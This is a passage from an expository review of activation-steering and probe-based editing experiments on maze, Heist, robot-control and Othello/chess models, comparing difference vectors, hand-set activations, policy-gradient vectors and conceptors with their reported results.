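The 0.88% should be close to zero if the channels conveyed only the position of the cheese. It is 70% as large as the change with cheese in a random place, and larger than either figure for the other channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that affect the actions unusually strongly in general. They also point out that an average over squares doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones.

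That second point has some merit. On most squares the mouse is in a corridor with one sensible way forward, wherever the cheese is, so even a complete change of destination would alter few actions. The decision squares are a better place to look for influence over the destination. But the averages do indicate that the eleven channels also carry other information about the maze, so editing them could affect more than cheese-seeking.

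### Setting one activation to +5.5

For the hand-designed edit, the researchers chose a target in the maze, found the corresponding cell of the 16×16 grid, and held channel 55 at +5.5 in that cell during every forward pass. They had tuned this value by hand on a single maze, and it is roughly nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese, which is about 0.6. The edit changes only one of 32,768 activations, but the mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the target, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores cheese.

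To measure this, Mini and colleagues used a normalized path probability,

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the target, and pᵢ is the probability of taking the correct action at step i. The root makes long and short paths comparable: if the agent takes the correct action with probability 0.7 at every step, the score is 0.7 whatever the length.

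They removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted each open square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Because the probabilities multiply at each step, this difference matters more on longer paths. On a path of 20 steps, a score of 0.647 means a chance of about 1 in 6,000 of walking straight to the target without a wrong move or pause, while 0.695 means about 1 in 1,450. The chance of eventually reaching the target is higher, since a mouse that takes a wrong turn can come back.

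The unedited agent already tends to walk towards the top right, so it needs little help to reach targets on that route, and this tendency accounts for part of each score. When the researchers edited a subset of seven channels, the agent scored about 0.9 for targets on the route to the top-right corner and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from that route. The edit still improved on the unedited agent at every distance, so the existing tendency doesn't fully explain the scores. The agent was harder to control in larger mazes.

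Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. This is plausible, but the edited channels could also explain some of the difference. Real cheese produces a pattern across several neighbouring cells in each channel, while the edit sets only one cell, at an artificial strength.

The scores also don't measure how well the artificial target competes with real cheese, because those mazes had no cheese. When a maze does contain cheese, setting one activation leaves the channel's response to it in place, so the network receives two signals. In a variant, the researchers overwrote the rest of channel 55 with −0.2, a typical value away from the cheese. The target attracted the mouse about as strongly as before, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less.

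### Does the edit change what the agent registers or what it pursues?

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as changing which goals the agent pursues. The edits might instead change the information that later layers receive about the maze. An edit that made cheese less important to the agent would work wherever the cheese was, but one that hid a particular piece from later layers would have to be recomputed for each position.

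The evidence favours the hiding explanation for the cheese vector. If the vector stood for a general attraction to cheese, subtracting it should work in any maze and adding it should strengthen the attraction, but neither happens in the 5×5 agent. Both failures make sense if the vector means roughly "there is cheese here", because adding that information makes little difference when the image already shows the cheese.

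Mini and colleagues also compared the edited agent with an unedited one in the same maze without cheese. The two agents behaved the same in two of the mazes shown, but differently in another. Some of the agreement follows from arithmetic, because at squares far enough from the cheese the subtraction reproduces the cheese-free activations exactly. The researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is an important part of what the vector does, but not all of it.

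The top-right vector is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. But the two mazes in the contrast pair have different walls, so the vector may just make the later layers respond as if there were a corridor to the corner. An agent that already tends to go up and right would then go further. This would also explain why subtracting the vector does so little in a maze that has no such corridor to hide. Turner counts a network as "wanting" something if it steers towards it in certain situations. Under that definition, a vector that creates the appearance of a corridor can also make the agent want the corner more, so the two explanations differ partly in how they use the word "want".

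A critic raised the same objection to channel 55, that it encodes where the cheese is and not any motivation to reach it. One of the researchers replied that a motivation must ultimately consist of simple computations, and that a circuit which draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is would be part of one. But he agreed that editing beliefs would not reliably control a much more capable agent, because such an agent could make complicated plans and it would be hard to work out which false belief would lead to the desired behaviour. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later built on the maze study with an agent that collects keys.

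### An earlier edit that blinded an agent to buzzsaws

The maze study includes no hand-designed removal to compare with the cheese vector, but an earlier study does. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, edited an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges buzzsaws and enemies to collect a coin at the end of a level. They looked for directions in one layer's channels that strongly influenced the network's estimate of its chance of success. They identified one direction for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left by inspecting the pictures that activated each direction most.

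They then permanently changed the next layer's weights to project the chosen direction out of its input. This has the same effect as projecting out the direction at every position on every forward pass. Each direction lay almost entirely along one channel, so the edit nearly disconnected that channel. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
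|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last row shows how much failures would have increased if the edit had completely blinded the agent. The buzzsaw edit produced about 39% of that increase. By repeating the procedure, Hilton and colleagues reached about 50%, but could go no further without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded, as the maze researchers later did, that the network has other ways of detecting the object.

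The buzzsaw edit left the other kinds of failure almost unchanged, but removing the direction for left-moving enemies also raised failures caused by right-moving ones, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn round, so some of these collisions may have involved an enemy that was moving left when the agent failed to register it. Counting completed levels is a coarse way to measure side effects, since an agent could become slower or clumsier and still collect the coin.

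This edit works wherever a buzzsaw appears, because it removes the direction at every position. A vector like the cheese vector would not suit the task, because the scenery scrolls as the character runs. If the vector were made with a buzzsaw in one part of the picture, subtracting it would soon change activations at the wrong positions.

### Comparing the vector with the hand-designed edit

The researchers didn't use a common measure that would let us rank the two methods in the maze. Subtracting the cheese vector removed a destination, and they measured the effect at one square with the cheese present, whereas they tested whether editing channel 55 could create a destination by measuring whole paths with the cheese absent. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 therefore can't be compared with the 0.647 as if both were success rates.

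Setting an activation by hand also makes it easier to send the mouse somewhere new. Once the team had found channel 55, they only had to set a different cell of the grid, whereas a difference vector for a new place would need another contrast pair.

In practice the methods overlap, since contrast pairs are a good way to find units worth editing. The team found channel 55 using the cheese vector, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) applies the idea more deliberately to the same agent. It compares two mazes that differ in one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed greatly between the mazes, and further tests suggested that high values there mean "go up".

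The author then set this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The agent reached the cheese in 52% of runs, up from 40%. It reached cheese it had previously missed in 15.7% of the mazes and missed cheese it had previously reached in 3.5%. Zero was a reasonable value for channel 121, which is often close to zero anyway, but it would have been a poor choice for another channel in that layer, whose values range from about 20 to 55.

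A vector and the hand-designed edits would be easy to compare directly in the maze. One could take a maze without cheese, compute the vector for cheese at the target, and add it to make the target a destination. At the starting square, this would have exactly the same effect as real cheese. Real cheese did better than the hand-designed edits, so the vector probably would too. Adding the cheese vector failed to increase cheese-seeking in other mazes, but this isn't evidence against the prediction, because the cheese in those mazes was already where the vector specified.

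One could try to remove a destination by hand by overwriting the eleven channels around the real cheese with the values they usually have elsewhere. This would probably leave some attraction to the cheese, just as the buzzsaw edit left the CoinRun agent partly able to dodge. In both tests, the vector would have the advantage of including the response of every unit in the layer, even those that nobody has identified.

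## Agents that collect keys, choose routes and handle objects

The mouse in the maze had only one object to pursue, so no edit had to make it prefer one object to another. Other researchers extended the work to Heist, a game from the same collection, in which an agent walks through a maze to a gem behind up to three locked doors. Each lock opens with a key of the same colour, and the agent has to fetch the blue key first, then the green, then the red.

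### Changing the target with a single number

The Heist researchers trained a network for about 800 million steps, and it mastered the game. The network had five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze agent. To see how it represented its target, they let the agent walk once through a T-shaped maze. At every step they showed the network four versions of the same scene, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end of the arm. These versions are matched like the inputs in a contrast pair.

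They found no channels reserved for a single object the way the cheese channels were. The same channels were active for all four objects but at different average levels, and the four averages rose and fell together as the agent walked. The correlation between these averages had a mean of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting the level should change the target. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so that the agent could take any object first. The unedited agent still went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. They then added the same constant c to every activation in a layer:

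h′ = h + c(1, 1, …, 1).

This is about as crude as a hand-designed edit can be, since the researcher chooses only a layer and one number, the constant c. In the fourth layer, c = +4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, and c = −5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate, but it more often collected nothing when c was far from zero.

To explain the green key, the researchers note that the average activation of one fourth-layer channel rises from −12.6 to −0.8 during an ordinary game as the agent collects the objects. Raising all the activations may therefore make the later layers respond as if the blue key were already gone. But a larger increase should then lead to the red key, and the red key came from lowering the activations. In the second layer, the red key peaked at a positive value instead, reaching 75% with c = +0.30, and the gem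 peaked at 12% with c = +0.40.

The researchers had to search for these constants because what was known about the encoding wasn't enough to derive them. Luck usually inflates the best result of a search a little, but it can't explain a rise from at most 7% to 94%.

They also tried steering towards and away from single objects with difference vectors, as Mini and colleagues had done with the cheese. They report that this worked far less well, but their summary gives no figures. This is surprising, because subtracting activations for the same maze with and without the blue key should give a vector that hides the key from the agent at the starting square, just as the cheese vector hid the cheese. Without knowing exactly which input pairs they used, it is hard to tell whether the vectors were poor or the agent behaves oddly when a key is missing.

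### Making the agent avoid a place

Maps of the channel activations suggested a more principled edit. Strongly negative activations trace the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and activations around an object jump to nearly zero once the agent has collected it. The researchers describe the negative values both as marking places of interest and as suppressing future targets. Setting an area to zero should make the agent ignore it under the first description, but draw the agent there under the second.

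The researchers clamped three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the clamped arms. This supports the idea that negative values mark places worth visiting. It also means the edit controls where the agent goes, not which object it pursues, so a researcher must know where the green key is to make the agent fetch it.

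Editing only 13 of the layer's 32 channels still kept the agent out of clamped areas in every trial. The researchers found this set by dropping channels one at a time. Removing any one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

Zero is within the normal range of these channels, since their activations approach zero when the agent has finished with a place. In another maze, the researchers held one channel at a chosen value in one cell, and different ranges of values attracted the agent to different objects. But most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These edits show how the later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may not be how the agent normally chooses a target.

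### Accurate probes in the wrong layers

Linear probes could read the agent's current target from the third layer with 99.3% accuracy. This showed that the information was present, but not that the network encoded it in the activation levels of shared channels. The researchers discovered this encoding by plotting average activations over whole games.

Probe accuracy was also a poor predictor of where an edit would work. The table compares probe accuracy with the largest share of runs in which adding a constant made the agent go to the gem first.

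| Layer | Probe accuracy for the current target | Most runs steered to the gem |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0% | 50% |
| Second | 96.6% | 12% |
| Fourth | 97.6% | 3% |

The 20% figure calls for some caution because several single channels in the first layer detect particular objects with more than 90% accuracy, and a probe on the whole layer could use those channels and ignore the rest. The probe may have been poorly fitted, or detecting an object may be easier than working out which object is the current target. In either case, a researcher who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have missed the best layer for steering towards the gem.

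Sparse autoencoders didn't provide a cleaner set of units. The researchers trained five for each of two layers, with four times as many features as channels. The agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals. But single features still redirected the agent to several objects, depending on the values the researchers clamped them to, and there was no feature for the green key alone.

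These results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training. The negative regions also appeared at other points, but the roles of individual channels changed, so the same 13 channels may not work even in an earlier version of the network.

The Heist researchers used probes only to read the target. *Searching for Goals* studies a transformer agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Steering with the weights of linear probes failed to make this agent pursue other goals, but an edit to the network's weights worked better.

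### A fork where the difference is zero

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) tested several methods on a much simpler choice. The agent crosses a small grid from left to right and can go round the middle by an upper or a lower route, each of which takes at least four moves. It was trained only to reach the goal, and it takes the upper route 43% of the time. The methods had to make it prefer whichever route was requested.

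They recorded runs of the unedited agent, discarded the failures, and labelled every activation in a run with the route taken. From these they made a difference vector, using the common recipe called Contrastive Activation Addition. They also tried K-Steer, which Oozeer and colleagues developed for language models. K-Steer trains a non-linear classifier c to recognize the label, and then moves each activation in the direction that most reduces a loss L, which is low when the classifier detects the desired label:

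h′ = h − α∇L(c(h)).

It resembles steering with a probe, but the direction varies from one activation to the next because the classifier isn't linear.

| Method | Upper route when requested | Lower route when requested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference vector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy-gradient vector | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

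The difference vector and K-Steer were indistinguishable from no edit, given the variation between repetitions. For the difference vector, Poupart and colleagues trace the failure to the starting square, where the routes separate. The network has no memory, so its activation there depends only on what it observes at that moment. It observes the same thing whether it is about to go up or down. If the activation is h in both cases, the difference is

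h − h = 0.

The vector they used was not zero, because it was an average over whole runs, but everything useful for telling the routes apart came from squares the agent reached after choosing. Adding the vector at the start may make the network respond as if the agent were already on the upper route, which needn't make it go up. The vector could even favour the wrong move at the fork, because the right move on the last square of the upper route is down, which the unedited agent chooses with probability 0.93, and the right move on the last square of the lower route is up. The figures for the difference vector fell slightly in both directions, but by too little to confirm this.

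Belrose's argument for the difference vector doesn't apply here, because at the fork no score computed from the activation can predict the labels better than a constant answer.

The failure comes from how the researchers chose the inputs, not from subtraction itself. They sorted runs by outcome, whereas Mini and colleagues changed the picture while keeping the mouse in place, so their activations differed at the moment of choice. The gridworld result is therefore not evidence against vectors such as the cheese vector. A matched pair for the gridworld would need two different observations at the starting square, perhaps with one route blocked in one of them, but an agent that had never encountered such a wall might not respond sensibly.

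### Using the action to find the direction

Poupart and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the actions. For every decision in the recorded runs, they calculate how a small change in the activation would affect the log-probability of the action taken. They weight this gradient by how well the rest of the run satisfied the new preference, and average over decisions:

v = mean of (G − b)∇ₕ log π(a | o).

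Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, G is the reward from that decision onwards, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. A run that takes the upper route has a reward of +1, and one that takes the lower route has a reward of −1.

With one run of each kind, the fork contributes ∇ₕ log π(up) − ∇ₕ log π(down). If the edited layer feeds directly into the action scores, so that each action's score is the dot product of h and that action's weights, this contribution equals w(up) − w(down), which isn't zero even though h is the same in both runs. In practice, one run per route was enough to raise the probability of taking the upper route to 0.82.

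This vector acted on two layers and the difference vector on only one. The extra layer doesn't explain the gap, because the vector still reached 0.81 when Poupart and colleagues confined their edit to the layer that the other methods used.

The edit adds the same vector on every square, so it also makes the agent more likely to go up where it should go down. On the last square of the upper route, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The average run lengthened from 4.36 to 4.54 moves.

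### The same method in chess and football

The chess test used Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a particular rating. Poupart and colleagues made one vector each for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles per tactic. They scaled each vector to change the network's move probabilities by about the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1.

On new puzzles, a tactic's own vector raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.403 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5. Adding all three vectors raised it by 0.804, a factor of about 2.2. Every tactic gained at least 50% more from a combination of vectors than from its own vector alone. Fine-tuning did about equally well, with gains of 0.382 and 0.807, but required storing 663,552 numbers instead of 1,152.

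Poupart and colleagues conclude that compatible objectives reinforce each other. The result also suggests that the vectors are not very specific. If a pin vector helps with forks, all three vectors may make puzzle-solving moves more likely in general. Testing each vector alone on the other two tactics would help to show whether they do. The combination changed the move probabilities much more, with a divergence of 0.689, so some of the extra gain may come from stronger steering.

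Each chess vector has one entry per channel, which the software adds at every square of the board. A version with separate entries for each square needed 64 times as many numbers and achieved a gain of only 0.208, about half as much. A fork can occur anywhere on the board, and 40 puzzles are too few to cover every location. In the maze, by contrast, a vector tied to positions worked well within its own maze.

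The researchers edited four ready-made team policies in a football simulator. One team completed 6 passes per match on average, and a vector fitted to reward completed passes raised this to 29.8. With a random vector that changed the action probabilities by about as much, the average was 5.6. Attempted passes rose from 12.8 to 64 with the fitted vector, so the completion rate stayed at about 47%. Vectors fitted on matches against one opponent also increased passing against the others.

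The method was much less reliable across the other teams and objectives. The researchers made vectors for completed passes, regaining possession and shots, using each team's own matches. The edited team did more of the rewarded action than the unedited one in only five of the twelve combinations of team and objective. One team's completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2. These are averages over five matches with large variation, so the smaller changes are weak evidence. Still, the gridworld success doesn't carry over to every setting in which many players share the credit for an outcome.

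### Robot policies and conceptors

Researchers can also edit activations to try to improve an agent's performance on a task it already attempts. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with policies that control robot arms. Most were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. For each task, they collected 15 runs, sorted them into successes and failures, and edited activations in one layer of the part of the network that generates movements.

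Their method describes each set of activations with a conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. If R is the covariance of the activations around their own mean, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹,

where the constant a, called the aperture, sets how much variation counts as a lot. A direction with variance λ is multiplied by λ/(λ + a⁻²). With a = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its length and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%.

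The researchers make one conceptor from the successes, C₊, and another from the failures, C₋. They then combine them to keep directions that matter in successes and not in failures:

C = [C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I]⁻¹.

The table shows what this does to a single direction, assuming that it is an axis of both conceptors.

| Direction varies a lot in | Success conceptor | Failure conceptor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
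| Successes only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Failures only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Finally, they blend the result with the original activation:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh.

The strength β was usually 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, the edit multiplies a direction in the first row by 0.98 and the others by about 0.91. It shrinks most of the activation slightly, leaves the few directions associated with success nearly unchanged, and never enlarges any direction.

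A conceptor measures variation around each set's own mean, so it doesn't capture the difference between the two means, which is all a difference vector uses.

### Success rates on robot tasks

Miao and colleagues compared the conceptors with a difference vector and with selected sparse autoencoder features added as a single direction. MetaWorld has short tabletop tasks, LIBERO-10 has longer household tasks, and RoboCasa has kitchen tasks in which the room and objects change every time. The table gives gains in percentage points. The conceptor results use the same edit at every step of generating a movement.

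| Benchmark and policy | Unedited success | Difference vector | Sparse autoencoder | Conceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | 69% | +10 | +8 | +25 |
| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 71% | 0 | +8 | +11 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 43% | +4 | +17 | +33 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 62% | +10 | +15 | +23 |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 40% | +2 | +9 | +15 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 59% | +3 | +10 | +16 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 32% | +4 | +10 | +13 |

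The MetaWorld rows cover ten tasks. On a larger set of 26, π0.5's success rate rose from 57% to 81%. In a control test, applying the same amounts of shrinking to random directions lowered success by 3 points on the 26 MetaWorld tasks and by 2 points for GR00T on RoboCasa, so the choice of directions matters.

The conceptors had the largest average gain in every row, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. Miao and colleagues say they chose the settings using the 15 fitting runs, yet some of their detailed tables give the best success rate over a sweep of settings. If they picked the best of nine settings on the 30 test runs, luck alone could add about 13 points to the measured success rate of a policy whose true rate is 50%. If the random control went through the same search, luck is less likely to explain the whole gain.

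The MetaWorld and LIBERO policies were also checkpoints from early in fine-tuning, because the fully trained versions fail too rarely to supply enough examples of failure. Some of the improvement may be what further training would have achieved anyway. This doesn't apply to GR00T and Diffusion Policy on RoboCasa, where the fully trained versions failed often enough to supply those examples.

The difference vector's small gains are consistent with the gridworld diagnosis, since these contrasts also came from outcomes. But conceptors use outcomes too, and Poupart and colleagues found that conceptors raised the upper-route probability only to 0.49. The robot tasks may suit conceptors better because success depends on many small movements, and the camera images already differ between a good approach and a bad one. In the gridworld, the result depends on a single move from the same observation.

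Miao and colleagues tested conceptors on a real robot that had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 attempts at each task. The conceptors improved the average success rate of π0.5 by 40%, with the largest improvement on the drawer task. The tests compared the edited policy only with unedited ones, so they don't show whether a difference vector would have helped as much.

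The evidence on transfer between tasks is harder to use. Miao and colleagues report that conceptors from one task often help with another, especially when the two tasks have similar failures. The overlap between failure conceptors correlated with the gain at 0.30 on LIBERO-10 and 0.49 on RoboCasa, while the overlap between success conceptors had almost no correlation with it. But some of the reported gains are impossible, such as an 80-point gain on a LIBERO-10 task that the unedited policy already completed 60% of the time. The researchers may have subtracted the success rate of the wrong task, in which case the correlations could also be wrong.

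## Board-game models: changing the board through a probe

Probe-based edits have worked much better in language models trained only on lists of board-game moves than in the Heist agent, where accurate probes didn't show researchers where to edit. The moves so far determine the position, so a short program can label every square for training a probe. Researchers can also check an edit exactly, because the rules determine which moves should be legal after one square changes.

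Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known of these models, Othello-GPT, in *Emergent World Representations*. (Kenneth Li later led the truthfulness experiments on LLaMA-7B.) In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 units and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves and gave it no information about the board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

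### Flipping one square

Suppose black opens at C5 (row C, column 5), which turns the white disc at D5 black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, the legal replies would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. An edit that changes only D5 should therefore remove C6 from the model's predictions and add B5, D3 and F5.

Li and colleagues made such edits with non-linear probes, small two-layer networks that classify a square as black, white or empty. In the best layer, these probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, while linear probes misclassified more than 20%. To flip D5, they run the model up to a middle layer and edit the activation at the latest move. They use the same kind of gradient step as K-Steer, and each step makes the probe more likely to classify D5 as white.

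After several such steps, it computes the next layer from the edited activation and repeats the procedure there, continuing to the last layer. Editing one layer is seldom enough, because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

To score an edit, the researchers take as many top-ranked moves as there are legal moves on the edited board, five in this case. They count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. These two counts are always equal, so a position with any error has at least two. Over 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, so at most 6% of the positions still had any error. Over 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The D5 example belongs to the second group,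 because black's first move always flips a disc. Success on such boards is good evidence that the edit changes an input to a general calculation, since the model was never trained on a game that leads to them.

### A direction for "mine"

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, which raised the accuracy of linear probes in the best layer from about 75% to 99.6%.

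To see why, suppose one unit is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc makes the unit +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, so no fixed weight on it can detect "black". The earlier 75% accuracy also meant less than it seemed to, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates that assuming discs never change colour would predict the squares more accurately.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could replace the repeated gradient steps with addition. To turn D5 white when white is to move, they add a multiple of the probe's direction for "D5 is mine" at each layer. The table gives the average errors over 1,000 test cases.

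| Change to one square | No edit | Non-linear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These edits also had to cover several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that the model builds its representation of the board gradually and uses it in many layers at once. So a probe may be able to read the board from one layer even if editing that layer alone isn't enough to control it.

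The error count can miss side effects, because a change to another square affects the count only if it alters the legal moves. In a student research report, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) found that flipping A1 in one case also flipped B2, according to the probe. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 were not at right angles, so adding one also moved the activation along the other. Li and colleagues had tried to protect the other squares by adding a penalty for changing them, but it didn't clearly help. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

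### Several squares, other rules and human games

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later repeated the edits in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They made the test harder by changing several squares at once, and errors stayed near zero. They used both ordinary linear probes and a probe that builds each direction from one vector for the square and another for the disc's colour. But they tried every combination of ten strengths for each test case. If they kept the best combination, the result shows what the directions can achieve when someone who knows the right answer sets the strengths.

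The directions also transfer between games with different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two Othello variants. In one variant, the game starts from a different layout, players can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. A probe trained on ordinary Othello edited this variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own probe, although the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67.

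In another pair of games, the rules were identical but the tokens stood for different squares. The two sets of directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised the cosine to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same kind of alignment. A probe from one of these games would therefore need to be rotated before it could edit the other's board.

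Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their method on an Othello model trained on human games, according to Karvonen (2024) in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. That model may not have had a consistent internal representation of the board to edit. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which a model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

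### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small, and trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, written out character by character. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece (six for each side), with up to 99.6% accuracy.

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations, without changing the list of moves in the input. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, up from 40.5%. The 40.5% is low because the unedited model often moves the piece that the edit deletes.

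The edit did more than stop the model from moving that piece. Only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. Moving a queen onto the vacated square would be one example. But 8% of the moves were illegal even on the edited board, and in one position the probe detected the remaining pawns less clearly after the edit.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the deletion with a new 12-layer model and nearly 500,000 edits. The edit raised the total probability that the model assigned to moves that are legal on the board without the piece from 0.41 to 0.89. A control showed that the edit's direction matters, not just its size. Random vectors of the same length left the model's preferred move unchanged in 98.75% of cases,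 compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction.

Davis and colleagues also added the activation from six tokens later in the same game. The probability of legal moves fell to 0.55 on the original board and was 0.62 on the later one. This result isn't evidence against difference vectors, because the researchers didn't subtract the current activation and so also added everything the two positions had in common.

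Vectors made with sparse autoencoders left the probability close to 0.41. One of these vectors was the difference between average feature activations with and without the piece, so its result tests the autoencoder as much as the subtraction. Neither chess study subtracted ordinary activations for positions with and without a piece, so neither shows whether a plain difference vector would edit the board better than a probe.

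### Changing the model's playing strength

Karvonen compared the two methods for player skill. Human games vary in quality, so estimating how good the players are helps a model predict the next move. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Karvonen made one vector by subtracting the probe's low-skill weights from its high-skill weights, and made the other, a difference vector, from 2,000 high-skill and 2,000 low-skill games that were not matched.

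The table shows win rates against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Games that tested raising skill began with 20 random moves, and games that tested lowering it began from the usual starting position.

| Model and aim | No edit | Difference vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, raise skill | 15.7% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| 16 layers, raise skill | 16.7% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 8 layers, lower skill | 49.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
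| 16 layers, lower skill | 69.6% | 11.9% | 7.9% |

Karvonen writes that difference vectors were more successful in all the skill tests, but these figures support that only for raising skill, and the one-point gap in the larger model could be due to chance. The probe lowered skill more, though a lower win rate is weaker evidence of precision than a higher one, since many kinds of damage make a player lose. Karvonen ruled out the crudest damage by requiring that over 98% of moves stay legal. The layers and strengths also differed between the methods, so the comparison doesn't control for side effects.

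The vector may have produced the large gains after random moves by making the model predict the moves of stronger players, and it probably didn't teach the model better chess. The skill probe classed 99.4% of these positions as low-skill, which suggests that the model was predicting weak players' moves without the vector. From the usual starting position, the difference vector raised the win rate by only 5.2 points in the smaller model and 2.7 in the larger.

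### From reading a board to using it

A successful edit shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model always depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, Othello-GPT often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But editing the model's representation of the board in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model apparently uses the board along with other methods.

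Baldwin trained a model on games in which each player favoured one corner, and a probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. A probe on a model trained without such players still reached 93%, because discs clustered in one corner reveal the preference. Adding the probe's direction sometimes changed the most probable move but never fully reversed the preference. It also disturbed the model's representation of the board, which later layers then repaired.

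Balogh and Jelasity (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models and played them against opponents that tried to provoke illegal replies. One opponent always chose the legal move that most increased the error of a linear board probe. If the model relied on the probed board, this strategy should have worked well. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67%. They also found that the directions that most affected the probe's error were almost at right angles to those that most affected the model's error on the next token. They conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of the models.

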